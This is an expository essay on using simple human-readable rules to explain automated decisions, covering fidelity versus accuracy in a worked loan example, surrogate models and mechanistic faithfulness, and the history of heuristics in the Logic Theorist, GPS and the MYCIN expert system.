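# Explaining automated decisions with simple human-readable heuristics

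## What counts as explaining a decision with a rule

Lenders, courts and hospitals use computer programs to make or help make many decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to release on bail and which patient to treat first. Some of these programs are too complicated for anyone to follow, and the people affected, as well as the staff and regulators responsible for the programs, often want a reason they can read. One common kind of reason is a heuristic, a simple procedure that usually gives a good enough answer without examining everything. *Heuristics in philosophy* describes heuristics as quick and easy to use but imperfectly reliable. The rule "Decline if there are two or more missed payments" fits that description because it uses one fact from the applicant's file and ignores the rest.

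A lender can use such a sentence in two ways. It can apply the sentence to decide loans, or it can let a complex model decide and offer the sentence as an account of what the model did. People often confuse the two uses, probably because the wording is identical, but the sentence has to pass different tests in each.

### Ten loan applications

A hypothetical lender has a complex model and the one-line rule above. It runs both on ten past loans, using only what it knew when each borrower applied, and compares the results with whether each borrower repaid. Declining someone who defaulted counts as a right decision, as does approving someone who repaid.

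| Applicant | Missed payments | Credit limit in use | Rule | Model | Borrower | Rule matches model | Model right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | approve | approve | repaid | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | approve | approve | repaid | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 40% | approve | approve | defaulted | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 0 | 15% | approve | approve | repaid | yes | yes | yes |
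| 5 | 1 | 55% | approve | approve | repaid | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 95% | approve | decline | defaulted | no | yes | no |
| 7 | 2 | 80% | decline | decline | defaulted | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | 2 | 85% | decline | decline | repaid | yes | no | no |
| 9 | 3 | 90% | decline | decline | defaulted | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | 4 | 100% | decline | decline | defaulted | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | | | | | | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

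Accuracy is the share of cases in which a rule or model matches the true outcome. Here, the model's accuracy is 80% and the rule's is 70%. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rule gives the same decision as the model it describes, which is 90% here. Fidelity does not depend on what the borrowers did.

The two numbers constrain each other only loosely. When the decision is yes or no and the rule and the model disagree on a case, exactly one of them is right. So if the model's accuracy is *a* and the rule's fidelity is *f*, the rule's accuracy is between *a* − (1 − *f*) and *a* + (1 − *f*), or between 70% and 90% in this example. The rule's accuracy is only 70% because the one case where it disagrees with the model is applicant 6, where the model was right. If it had disagreed on applicant 8 instead, it would have been more accurate than the model.

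Accuracy and fidelity can also both be high for a rule that treats every applicant the same, if one of the two outcomes is rare. In the consumer-loan data that Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar used in *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), 10.1% of loans default, so the rule "approve everyone" is about 90% accurate. Its fidelity to any model that approves 95% of applicants is 95%. Gadzinski and Castello warn about this problem with accuracy in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* (2022), which covers short-term loans to British borrowers, and they weigh the two kinds of mistake separately. The same warning applies to fidelity.

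### The forms a rule can take

A decision rule turns a few facts into a decision. Decision rules come in five common forms, the shortest of which is a single if-then statement, such as the loan rule.

- An if-then statement: if there are two or more missed payments, decline; otherwise approve.
- An ordered list, in which the first line that applies settles the matter: if less than 20% of the credit limit is in use, approve; else if there are two or more missed payments, decline; else approve.
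- An unordered set, in which any one match is enough: decline if there are two or more missed payments, or if there is one missed payment and more than 90% of the limit is in use.
- A small tree, in which the answer to one question determines the next: applicants with two or more missed payments face a question about how long they have held their job, and everyone else faces one about credit in use.
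- A points score: two points for two or more missed payments, one point for a single missed payment, one point for using more than 90% of the limit; decline at two points.

The order of the list matters. An applicant with three missed payments and 10% of the limit in use gets the loan, but would be refused if the first two lines were swapped. Otherwise, the logical forms are closely related. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that every ordered list is a one-sided tree, and that anyone can turn a tree into a list by writing out each path through it. A fast-and-frugal tree is a tree that can stop with a decision after each question. Gadzinski and Castello show one with two questions, in which the lender refuses anyone who has held their job for five years or less, then refuses anyone who has ever defaulted, and lends to everyone else.

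Any of these forms can become too large to read, as a points score with two hundred lines would be. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of methods for fitting such rules, finds no universal agreement on what makes a model interpretable, but reports a general view that rules, scores and trees are comprehensible when they are small.

### Deciding, and describing what decides

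If the lender discards its model and decides by the rule, then "we declined you because you had two missed payments" is true, because the rule is how the lender made the decision and not a separate explanation that could be wrong. The rule may still be unfair or too inaccurate. For example, it would give a loan to applicant 6, who would default.

If a model makes the decision, a rule offered as an explanation is a claim about the model, and it may be false. The model is typically a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its workings. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary, so outsiders never see it. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a black box's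 decisions. Surrogates for whole models are usually linear formulas, trees or rules, according to *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022).

The distinction is well established, under various names. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call a model that people can read directly "self-interpretable" and an account added afterwards "post-hoc". The distinction blurs in practice because engineers often extract a rule from a complex model and then use the rule in its place. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) treats describing a model and replacing it as separate tasks, and measures the first by fidelity to the model and the second by accuracy on new cases. It also notes that some comparisons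 in the field report predictive performance but not fidelity.

### Inside the black box

Suppose the invented lender's model is a neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in forty figures about an applicant. Its first layer multiplies each figure by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It does this a hundred times with different weights, producing a hundred intermediate numbers called activations. A second layer does the same with those activations to produce another hundred, and a last step combines these into a single estimate of risk. The lender declines the applicant if the estimate is above a cut-off. Even this small network has 40 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 14,100 weights.

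A training program, not a programmer, sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, compares the network's estimates with what past borrowers did, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown, not built. Anyone who has the file can inspect every weight and activation exactly, but it is hard to work out what procedure the 14,100 numbers implement.

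A language model is a large neural network, often with billions of weights, whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. It writes one piece at a time, rerunning its calculation on all the text so far. A lender could describe an applicant to it in words, ask for a decision and then ask for a reason. The model generates the reason the same way it generated the decision, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reason matches the calculation behind the decision.

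"Heuristic" has a different meaning at each of these levels. In the first problem-solving programs, it was a hint about which step to try next in a search. In lending, it is a rule of thumb for deciding. In research on neural networks, it is a pattern detector, a small part of the network whose activation rises when, say, an account runs out of money in the last week of each month, and which slightly raises the risk estimate. Programmers wrote the search hints and a loan officer can state a rule of thumb, but nobody wrote the detector, so researchers have to find it before anyone can read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks may in some cases rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", but they cite others that have learned genuine algorithms.

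### Three questions to put to a rule

*Does the rule predict the decisions?* Fidelity answers this, for the kind of cases on which someone measured it. The loan rule scores 90%.

Only tests with people can show whether they can use a rule. In a forward simulation test, a person predicts the model's decision on a given case. In a counterfactual simulation test, a person sees a case and the model's decision on it, then predicts what the model would decide if the case differed in a stated way. The loan rule is very easy to use, since it only requires counting to two, and a person who applied it would predict nine of the ten decisions correctly.

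Prediction and use can pull apart. Lumadjeng and colleagues started from an equation for loan default with 42 features and simplified it in stages. Their performance measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, would give random guessing about 0.10 on these data. Cutting the equation to seven features moved the score only from 0.886 to 0.885. Rewriting it as a sentence about which features are high and which are low brought it down to 0.642, and turning it into a points score brought it to 0.329. The 36 people in their survey, mostly from finance and machine learning, found the sentence and the points score easier to understand than the seven-feature equation. (Several of the seven features, such as interest received so far, exist only once a loan is running, so these rules sort live loans and not applications.)

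On a second data set, the sentence performed as well as the full equation (0.381 against 0.380) but ranked the borrowers noticeably differently. The rank correlation between the two was 0.744, where 1 means the same order. Lumadjeng and colleagues call this correlation "fidelity", and it is a finer measure than the share of matching decisions.

A rule is *mechanistically faithful* if it describes the steps that the model takes, and the table doesn't show whether this rule does. Suppose the lender's engineers find that all forty of the network's inputs come from account balances and none from missed payments. People short of money tend both to miss payments and to run up balances, so the rule tracks the decisions without mentioning anything that the network computes. An equally short rule based on a different fact, "decline if more than 75% of the credit limit is in use", matches the model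 on all ten cases in the table, but it may not describe the network's procedure either.

The failure has practical consequences. Applicant 7, told that two missed payments caused the rejection, gets one of them removed from the record as a bank error and applies again. The model rejects the application again because the balances have not changed. Or the lender starts offering student loans and receives applications from people who forget bills but owe very little. These are out-of-distribution inputs, cases that differ systematically from those used to fit the rule. The rule and the model may disagree constantly on them, even though they agreed on 90% of the earlier cases.

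Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust any of them. This seems to count only the more visible errors. Anyone who compares the rule with the decision on applicant 6 can see that the rule does not account for it. The other nine explanations look right, but in this example they are also wrong about the model.

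Rudin's second argument, which applies to those nine, is that a surrogate can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. Her real-world example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS, found that the surrogate depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

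When researchers already know what a network computes, they can check directly whether an explanation follows the same steps. An explanation can match the network's outputs without doing so, which Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares to different sorting algorithms producing the same sorted list. Olah trained a simplified stand-in to reproduce the outputs of a tiny network that computes absolute values. When one input made up about 5% of the training data, the stand-in developed a component, absent from the original, that responded to that input and supplied its answer outright. Olah presents the result as preliminary, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in another toy network with known workings. There, the explanatory tool rewrote multi-step chains as sums of single steps and still matched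 the network's behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require more than matching outputs. The intermediate values in the explanation must also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A one-line rule has no intermediate values to compare, so it is at a disadvantage under this standard. The gap between a surrogate and the original model matters especially when someone wants to rule something out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that failing to find a mechanism in a surrogate does not show that the original lacks it. For example, if a lender finds no trace of postcode in its surrogate, its model may still use postcode.

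Even a rule that passed all three tests would describe the model, not borrowers. Oh and Jin (2026) make this point about science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A model's predictions can match outcomes, and an explanation can match the model, even if the model works quite differently from the thing it predicts. Heavy credit use could drive the network's refusals without causing default. To learn whether it causes default, the lender would need evidence about borrowers, for instance from changing some customers' credit limits and seeing who repays.

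## Heuristics in the first problem-solving programs

The mathematician George Polya used the word "heuristic" for the study of how people find solutions. His book *How to Solve It* (1945) deals with the reasoning that comes before a proof, and much of it consists of questions for a teacher to ask. In one example, a student has to find the diagonal of a box from its length, width and height. If the teacher asks "Do you know a related problem?", the student may recall that Pythagoras' theorem gives the diagonal of a flat rectangle. The student can use the theorem to find the diagonal of the box's floor, which forms a right-angled triangle with the box's height, and then use it again to find the diagonal of the box. The teacher's question does not guarantee a solution, but it gives the student a sensible place to start.

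According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Allen Newell, later one of the founders of artificial intelligence, studied physics at Stanford and took every class Polya taught there. Newell's early papers on his problem-solving programs do not cite Polya, and in 1983 Newell himself reflected on the lack of explicit influence. Laird and Rosenbloom suspect, as Newell did, that the influence was real but implicit. Simon's memoir of his long collaboration with Newell, *Allen Newell* (1997), gives Polya a larger role. According to Simon, Newell left Stanford aware that people could investigate the process of discovery, and a shared fascination with heuristic helped the two find common ground when they met in 1952.

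Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, studied decision making in organisations. Allen Newell worked for the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, where he and the programmer Cliff Shaw had made a calculating machine print simulated radar maps. All three men learned from that work that computers could handle symbols as well as numbers. Newell first planned a chess program, but the group soon turned to logic, in part because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's derivation of mathematics from logical axioms. Simon worked through the new program by hand on 15 December 1955. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) described it the following July. The program, which became known as the Logic Theorist, produced its first proof on a computer on 9 August 1956.

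### Working backwards to a proof

The Logic Theorist starts with a list of statements that it may take as given (axioms and theorems already proved) and one statement to prove. The rules of logic permit an enormous number of steps forward from the axioms, and almost all of them lead somewhere irrelevant. The program therefore begins at the other end, with the theorem, and looks for something that would be enough to establish it. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, list four methods, which the program tries in this order:

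- Substitution: turn a known theorem into the target by replacing its variables. "p implies (q or p)" becomes "r implies (r or r)" if r replaces both p and q. The program may also replace a connective by its definition, since "A implies B" means "not-A or B".
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B", then try to prove A.
- Forward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "a implies b", then try to prove "b implies c".
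- Backward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "b implies c", then try to prove "a implies b".

Only substitution completes a proof. Detachment and chaining replace the problem with a new one, which the program adds to a list of subproblems and tries to solve with the same four methods.

Newell and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem "p implies p". Substitution fails because no stored theorem is similar enough. Detachment finds "p implies (p implies p)", which has the right form, but this leaves the subproblem of proving p, an arbitrary sentence that may be false. Forward chaining succeeds because the program already has the theorem "p implies (p or p)", so it only needs to prove "(p or p) implies p". That is an axiom, and substitution finds it at once.

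The program holds dozens of theorems in memory, and trying to match each one against every subproblem would take a long time. It therefore computes a rough description of each statement from the number of levels in it, the number of different variables and the number of places where a variable can stand. It treats two statements as similar if their descriptions agree. For example, "p implies (p or p)" and "q implies (q implies q)" are similar because each has a single variable, with one place on the left and two on the right. The program attempts substitution only in theorems similar to the subproblem, which in practice are about a tenth of the list. This heuristic guides the search, but it can fail because a theorem that looks different may be the one that would have worked.

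### What the heuristics were worth

The obvious alternative to heuristics was to generate every possible proof in a fixed order until the wanted theorem appeared. Newell and colleagues estimated that the best exhaustive procedure they could devise would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. In *Human Problem Solving*, a review of their theory as of 1970, Simon and Newell put the number of possibilities at 10 raised to a power in the hundreds or thousands. To find its harder proofs, the Logic Theorist typically searched a tree of about 50 branches.

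In the main experiment, the team gave the program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica* and then the first 52 theorems of its second chapter, in the book's order. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, or 73%. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The Logic Theorist stopped without proving the other 14, whereas the exhaustive procedure would eventually have found a proof of any theorem that has one.

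The team measured the effects of some heuristics. Computing the descriptions of the axioms in advance took about twenty seconds and reduced computing time in later stages by about a third. The effect of reusing proved theorems depended on which ones were in memory. With all the earlier theorems, the program found a one-step proof of Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With only the axioms, it found no proof. When the team restored just Theorem 2.03 as a hint, the program found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes.

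But having every earlier theorem available slowed the proof of Theorem 2.48. It took about 45 minutes, because the program explored so many dead ends, compared with about 15 minutes when only the axioms and Theorem 2.16 were available. The heuristic "use what you have already proved" therefore made one proof possible but tripled the time for another. These runs test the effect of stored theorems much more directly than that of the four methods, and they don't show how to predict in general which theorems a larger memory will help prove.

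### A machine's heuristics as a theory of a person

The 1958 paper appeared in a psychology journal and was about human thought. Its central claim was that an explanation of someone's behaviour "is provided by a program of primitive information processes that generates this behavior". Newell, Shaw and Simon used a machine's heuristics to explain a complicated person, whereas the lender in the previous section wanted to explain a complicated machine with a simple rule that a person could follow. They thought a program describes behaviour in the way that a differential equation describes a circuit, and they did not claim that brains physically resemble computers.

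Newell, Shaw and Simon built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, not to fit human data, but they believed that a practical program would have to use many of the processes that people use. Their evidence that it resembled human problem solving was therefore qualitative. Like a person, the program solved a problem more easily when it already had useful intermediate results, and a hint could help it solve problems it could not otherwise solve. It also stuck to one approach until it had exhausted it, which psychologists call "set". Finally, the program could prove theorems, while no rival theory of problem solving had been specific enough to show that it could do the task.

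The paper mentions the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes. It replies that nobody had specified another mechanism, apart from brute force, that could find these proofs. That makes the program little more than a candidate explanation of how people find them, and Simon and Newell seem to have come to agree. In their 1970 review they called the evidence about process "slender" and wrote that programs like the Logic Theorist explain human behaviour only to the extent that they find solutions by the same processes as people. This is the mechanistic faithfulness described in the previous section, applied to a human mind instead of the lender's network.

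To test for that, they needed a record of the steps people take. Psychologists had discredited introspection as a source of data decades earlier, so the team had to show that thinking aloud was different. People who think aloud report what they are working on as they work on it, rather than offering a theory about their own minds, as they do when they introspect. Newell and colleagues regarded these reports as behaviour, just like circling an answer on a test. That does not settle what researchers can infer from the reports about hidden processes. In his memoir, Simon says a single thought process lasts a few hundred milliseconds, so a spoken record must leave out a great deal.

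### Means-ends analysis

Simon recalls that at a workshop in the summer of 1957, he and Newell extracted a new heuristic, means-ends analysis, from the record of one person solving logic problems. The solver compares the current situation with the goal, finds a difference, recalls an action that usually reduces differences of that kind, takes it, and compares again. This procedure became the core of the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon built with Shaw.

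GPS kept its general procedure separate from its knowledge of any particular subject. Users had to supply a way of representing situations, a set of operators (the permitted actions) and information about which operators reduce which differences. Suppose the operators are two rules of logic. One swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or", which changes their positions. The other rewrites "A implies B" as "not-A or B", which changes the connective. The task is to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

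| Current expression | Difference from the target | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | R is on the wrong side | swap the sides of "and" |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | the left part has "implies" where the target has "or" | rewrite "implies" as "or" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | swap the sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | none | stop |

Each row involves three nested goals. The outermost is to transform the current expression into the target. Because the two differ, GPS sets up a subgoal of reducing a particular difference, and within that a subgoal of applying a particular operator. This produces a new expression, and GPS starts again with the goal of transforming that one. In the second row, the rewriting turns "not-P implies Q" into "not-not-P or Q", and the two negations cancel.

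Every operator in this problem can be applied immediately. Often the relevant operator cannot, and GPS then sets a subgoal of changing the expression until it can. That subgoal may require another, and so on. This gave the program much of its power, but means-ends analysis does not guarantee success. Simon describes the program's tendency to go deeper and deeper into subgoals, with no way for the top levels to regain control.

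### The program and the student

In *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon compared the program's trace with what a student said while working on the same problem. The student had a sheet of twelve rules and had to turn "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not (not-Q and P)".

The student and GPS began alike. The student considered a rule that keeps one half of an "and" statement and discards the other, but dropped it because it would lose either the P or the Q, and the target contains both. GPS also tried this rule and rejected the results because they lacked a letter. The student next wanted to use a rule that merges two "or" statements sharing a term, and changed each "implies" into an "or" to make the rule fit. GPS reached the same expression, "(not-R or not-P) and (R or Q)", through the same subgoals. They differed slightly in that the student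 handled both halves of the expression together, while GPS handled them one after the other.

The merging rule still did not fit, because one half had "not-R" and the other "R". The student decided that changing the right-hand half had been a mistake, returned to the earlier expression and changed only the left half. GPS had no way of reconsidering a past step. It applied the same rule in reverse to the right-hand half, which undid the change. Both ended up with "(not-R or not-P) and (not-R implies Q)". Although the expressions matched, Newell and Simon counted this as a departure because nothing in the program corresponded to the student's correction.

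The comparison was much more demanding than any test of the Logic Theorist. But it involved only one person and one problem, and the researchers had taken many of the program's basic mechanisms from records of the same kind, so some resemblance was to be expected.

Later work used other tasks, including a puzzle in which people must replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways of assigning the other nine digits. Simon and Newell calculate that trying five a minute would take a month, yet many people finish within ten minutes by working on whichever column has the fewest unknowns. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5, so T is 0 with 1 to carry. The solvers Simon and Newell studied then found E, R, A, L and G in roughly the same order.

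Simon and Newell attribute most of this regularity to the puzzle rather than to the mind, since any careful solver who took the most constrained column first would have to proceed in roughly that order. The better people adapt to a task, the less their behaviour shows about how their minds are built. Inefficient behaviour shows more. Chess players, for example, follow one line of moves for some distance, return to the starting position and then follow another. A program can search more efficiently by keeping a list of promising positions and always continuing from the best one. None of the people studied did that in any of the tasks because, according to Simon and Newell, it would require remembering far more positions than human short-term memory can hold. A program that searches less efficiently, as people do, is therefore a better theory of how they solve problems.

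By 1970 researchers had tested the theory in detail on chess, logic proofs and these letter puzzles. Means-ends analysis had been central for a decade, but now looked like a special case of a broader ability to extract useful information from a problem. Critics complained that all three areas were highly structured, and that the theory covered only what happened after someone had decided how to represent the problem.

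Simon and Newell largely conceded the point about representation, and their own example shows how much of a problem's difficulty can lie there. A tennis club with 109 entrants wants to know the smallest number of matches that will produce a winner. There are far too many possible pairings to search, but each match eliminates one player and 108 players must be eliminated, so the answer is 108 however the players are paired. The hard part is seeing the problem this way, and Simon and Newell had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people do that. They rejected the idea that everything after this step is trivial, since people who have solved one chess problem or letter puzzle still find the next one difficult.

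### Why the program could be read

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) remarked that programs are not black boxes, because people design them and can look inside them. This was true in a strong sense of the Logic Theorist, because its heuristics were the instructions that the computer carried out. When the program rejected a theorem as dissimilar, it did so by running a similarity test that a programmer had written as a routine. Nobody had to fit a simpler model to the program's outputs and hope that it worked in the same way.

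The team could also make the program print each subproblem and each method it tried, successful or not, at any level of detail. Newell and colleagues pointed out that they could establish exactly how this printout corresponded to the processes inside the machine, which they could not do for a person thinking aloud.

Even so, the program's behavior was hard to predict from reading it. Its designers knew everything in its memory at the start and could in principle predict every step, but they wrote that the only practical way to make a detailed prediction was to have a person carry out the program by hand. Hardly anyone could pass such a forward simulation test in reasonable time. A complete trace of the 45-minute proof of Theorem 2.48 would list every dead end, but no single line would show why there were so many. The team learned the reason from a second run with a smaller memory.

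The program's behaviour also looked different depending on how much of it the team printed. A short printout might suggest sudden insight where a longer one would show a good deal of trial and error. Simon and Newell warned that any translation of the program into everyday English is inexact, and that a reader who sees the word "search" may imagine a little person inside the head doing the searching. Some of these difficulties returned in the 1970s, when engineers built expert systems out of hundreds of readable rules.

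### Good enough moves and the search hypothesis

The Logic Theorist stopped at the first proof it found and did not look for a shorter one. This is reasonable in logic, because a proof is either valid or not. Chess has no comparable test for a single move, except at the end of the game. Newell's chess design of 1955 therefore included what Simon calls "aspiration levels", which would let the program stop searching once it found a good enough move. Nobody built that design, but the group borrowed from it for a chess program of 1958.

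The idea was central to Simon's work on decisions, where he named it *satisficing*. Someone selling a car might decide to take the first offer of at least £5,000, and to lower the figure if no such offer arrives within a month. The seller can follow this rule without knowing what other offers might still come, which they would need to know to find the best possible price. They may accept £5,000 on Monday and miss an offer of £6,000 on Tuesday, but "it was the first offer that met my minimum" is a complete and true account of the decision. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later built on Simon's work in studying short rules for making decisions.

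The 1976 lecture generalized two decades of such work into the heuristic search hypothesis, which concerns "physical symbol systems". A physical symbol system is anything that stores symbols, combines them into larger structures and changes those structures by definite processes. Newell and Simon included both people and computers. According to the hypothesis, such a system solves a problem by generating possible solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes the test for a solution. It has to search selectively because its resources are limited. In a game with 30 possible moves at every position, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences.

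Heuristics can limit this growth by choosing where to continue from, for example the position that seems closest to the goal, and by choosing what to do there, as means-ends analysis does. Sometimes they remove the need to choose. To solve AX + B = CX + D, one subtracts CX from both sides because the solution has no X on the right, then subtracts B because it has no constant on the left, then divides by A − C. Each step reduces a difference, and none is wasted. Newell and Simon treat this as a search with a single branch and conclude that the amount of search does not measure intelligence.

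Newell and Simon presented the heuristic search hypothesis as an empirical law comparable to the germ theory of disease, which gives doctors a kind of cause to look for without identifying any particular germ. This generality makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If searching a million chess positions and solving an equation in three steps both count as heuristic search, little problem solving falls outside it. In the same lecture, they made the more definite judgement that experience had made brute-force search a much less promising route to good chess. That judgement has held up poorly, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with the help of a search through many millions of positions a second.

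Newell and Simon had better evidence about human players. Grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, and research on chess masters suggested that they need so few because they recognise patterns on the board that bring suitable moves to mind. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level play requires something like 50,000 of these patterns. A master could perhaps explain any one of them in a sentence, but nobody could take in all 50,000 as an explanation of how the master plays.

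## Why the rules of expert systems did not explain their advice

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a specialised field using knowledge its builders collected from experts. In 1972, a group at Stanford University began developing MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, to advise doctors on which organisms might be causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. Its medical knowledge consisted of hundreds of if-then rules. The group expected these rules to make the program both effective and easy to understand.

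A typical rule uses an organism's shape under the microscope and its reaction to a dye called the Gram stain. If the stain is negative and the organism is round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule's certainty factor of 0.8 expresses how strongly the conclusion follows when the conditions definitely hold.

MYCIN works backwards, setting up subgoals much as the General Problem Solver did. To identify an organism, it collects every rule with a conclusion about identity and tries them one after another. The *Neisseria* rule depends on the stain result, so finding that result becomes a new goal. MYCIN tries any other rules that can supply it and, if there are none, prompts the doctor for it.

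### Asking why and how

A doctor who wondered about one of these questions could type WHY instead of answering it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program produced its reply. During a consultation it kept a record of each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal and whether they had succeeded. It could also translate any rule into English, because its builders had made all the rules from about 60 basic components and written a template for each component.

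In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed what it had already established, that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and then printed the rule it was trying to apply. Under this rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

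When the doctor typed WHY again, the program moved up one level. It needed the category to determine the organism's identity, and it printed the rule connecting the two. HOW worked in the other direction. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had determined that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 27. It answered the same question about the organism being Gram-negative with "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

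The printed rule is a translation of the instruction that MYCIN was carrying out, so the explanation is mechanistically faithful, unlike the lender's one-line rule. But MYCIN could answer WHY only by stating which rule needed the information and what that rule would conclude. Randall Davis, who developed the facility, pointed out at the time that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other kinds of why-question. For example, a doctor could not find out from it why an infection caught outside hospital should suggest this family of bacteria.

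### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and soon got lost in the medical jargon. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls writing an essay in April 1975 called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" He later worked on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, but the explanation facility could do surprisingly little for a student. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, edited from a 1983 article, describes what was missing.

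The rule in the essay's title reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic that accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule mentions neither effect, and MYCIN works without them. The steps between the child's age and the advice are the same for every patient, so the program doesn't have to work through them each time.

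People need to know the reason for a rule, for instance to judge when to break it. The rule against giving tetracycline to young children is there to protect their teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to prescribe the drug anyway when the infection might kill the child, but MYCIN has no basis for making that exception.

Clancey's example separates two things that people might expect from an explanation: a trace, which shows that the program used a rule and where, and a justification, which shows why the rule is reasonable to use. Even a perfect trace can lack a justification, because a rule can describe exactly what the system does without including the reasons for doing it.

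Experts often did not have in mind the reasons that their rules left out. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or came up with a reason so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. It is also hard to say where a justification should stop. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth. According to Clancey, an explanation satisfies when it reaches something the listener already accepts, such as that people do not want black teeth.

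An explanation can be satisfying without being true. Medical students long learned to think of bacteria as eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Biologists have since discredited that account, but it still works as a memory aid. Its fault is the opposite of the tetracycline rule's, because it gives people a usable reason that is false.

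### What else the rules left out

Besides causes, the rules left out what each condition was for. Clancey found that the conditions in a rule could serve quite different purposes, but the rule language treated them all alike. Rule 535 has five conditions and concludes that certain bacteria may be causing a patient's meningitis.

| Condition | Its job in the program |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | makes MYCIN settle the kind of infection first |
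| There is only circumstantial evidence | limits the rule to cases without direct laboratory evidence |
| The meningitis is bacterial | makes MYCIN settle the type of meningitis next |
| The patient is over 17 | saves asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | is the medical evidence |

The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, because all five must hold. But MYCIN checks them from top to bottom, so putting the last condition first would make it ask about drinking before establishing whether the patient had meningitis. The rule writers chose the order so that MYCIN would first establish that there is an infection, then that it is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and only then consider particular bacteria. A teacher would tell students to work from the general to the specific. MYCIN followed this strategy but could not state it, because nobody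 had written it down in the program.

At other points, the order of MYCIN's questions followed no strategy. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in. The questions in one consultation covered neurosurgery, then crowded housing, alcohol, hospital infection, throat inflammation, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. Often one question came before another only because of the rule numbers, though a student might reasonably look for a diagnostic plan behind the sequence.

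The rules also left out the classifications that connect medical facts. Nothing in MYCIN stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Rule 543 links steroids to three organisms, and another rule links a low white blood cell count to the same three. A physician sees that in both cases the patient's defences are weak, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. A student with only the rules has to memorise two separate lists.

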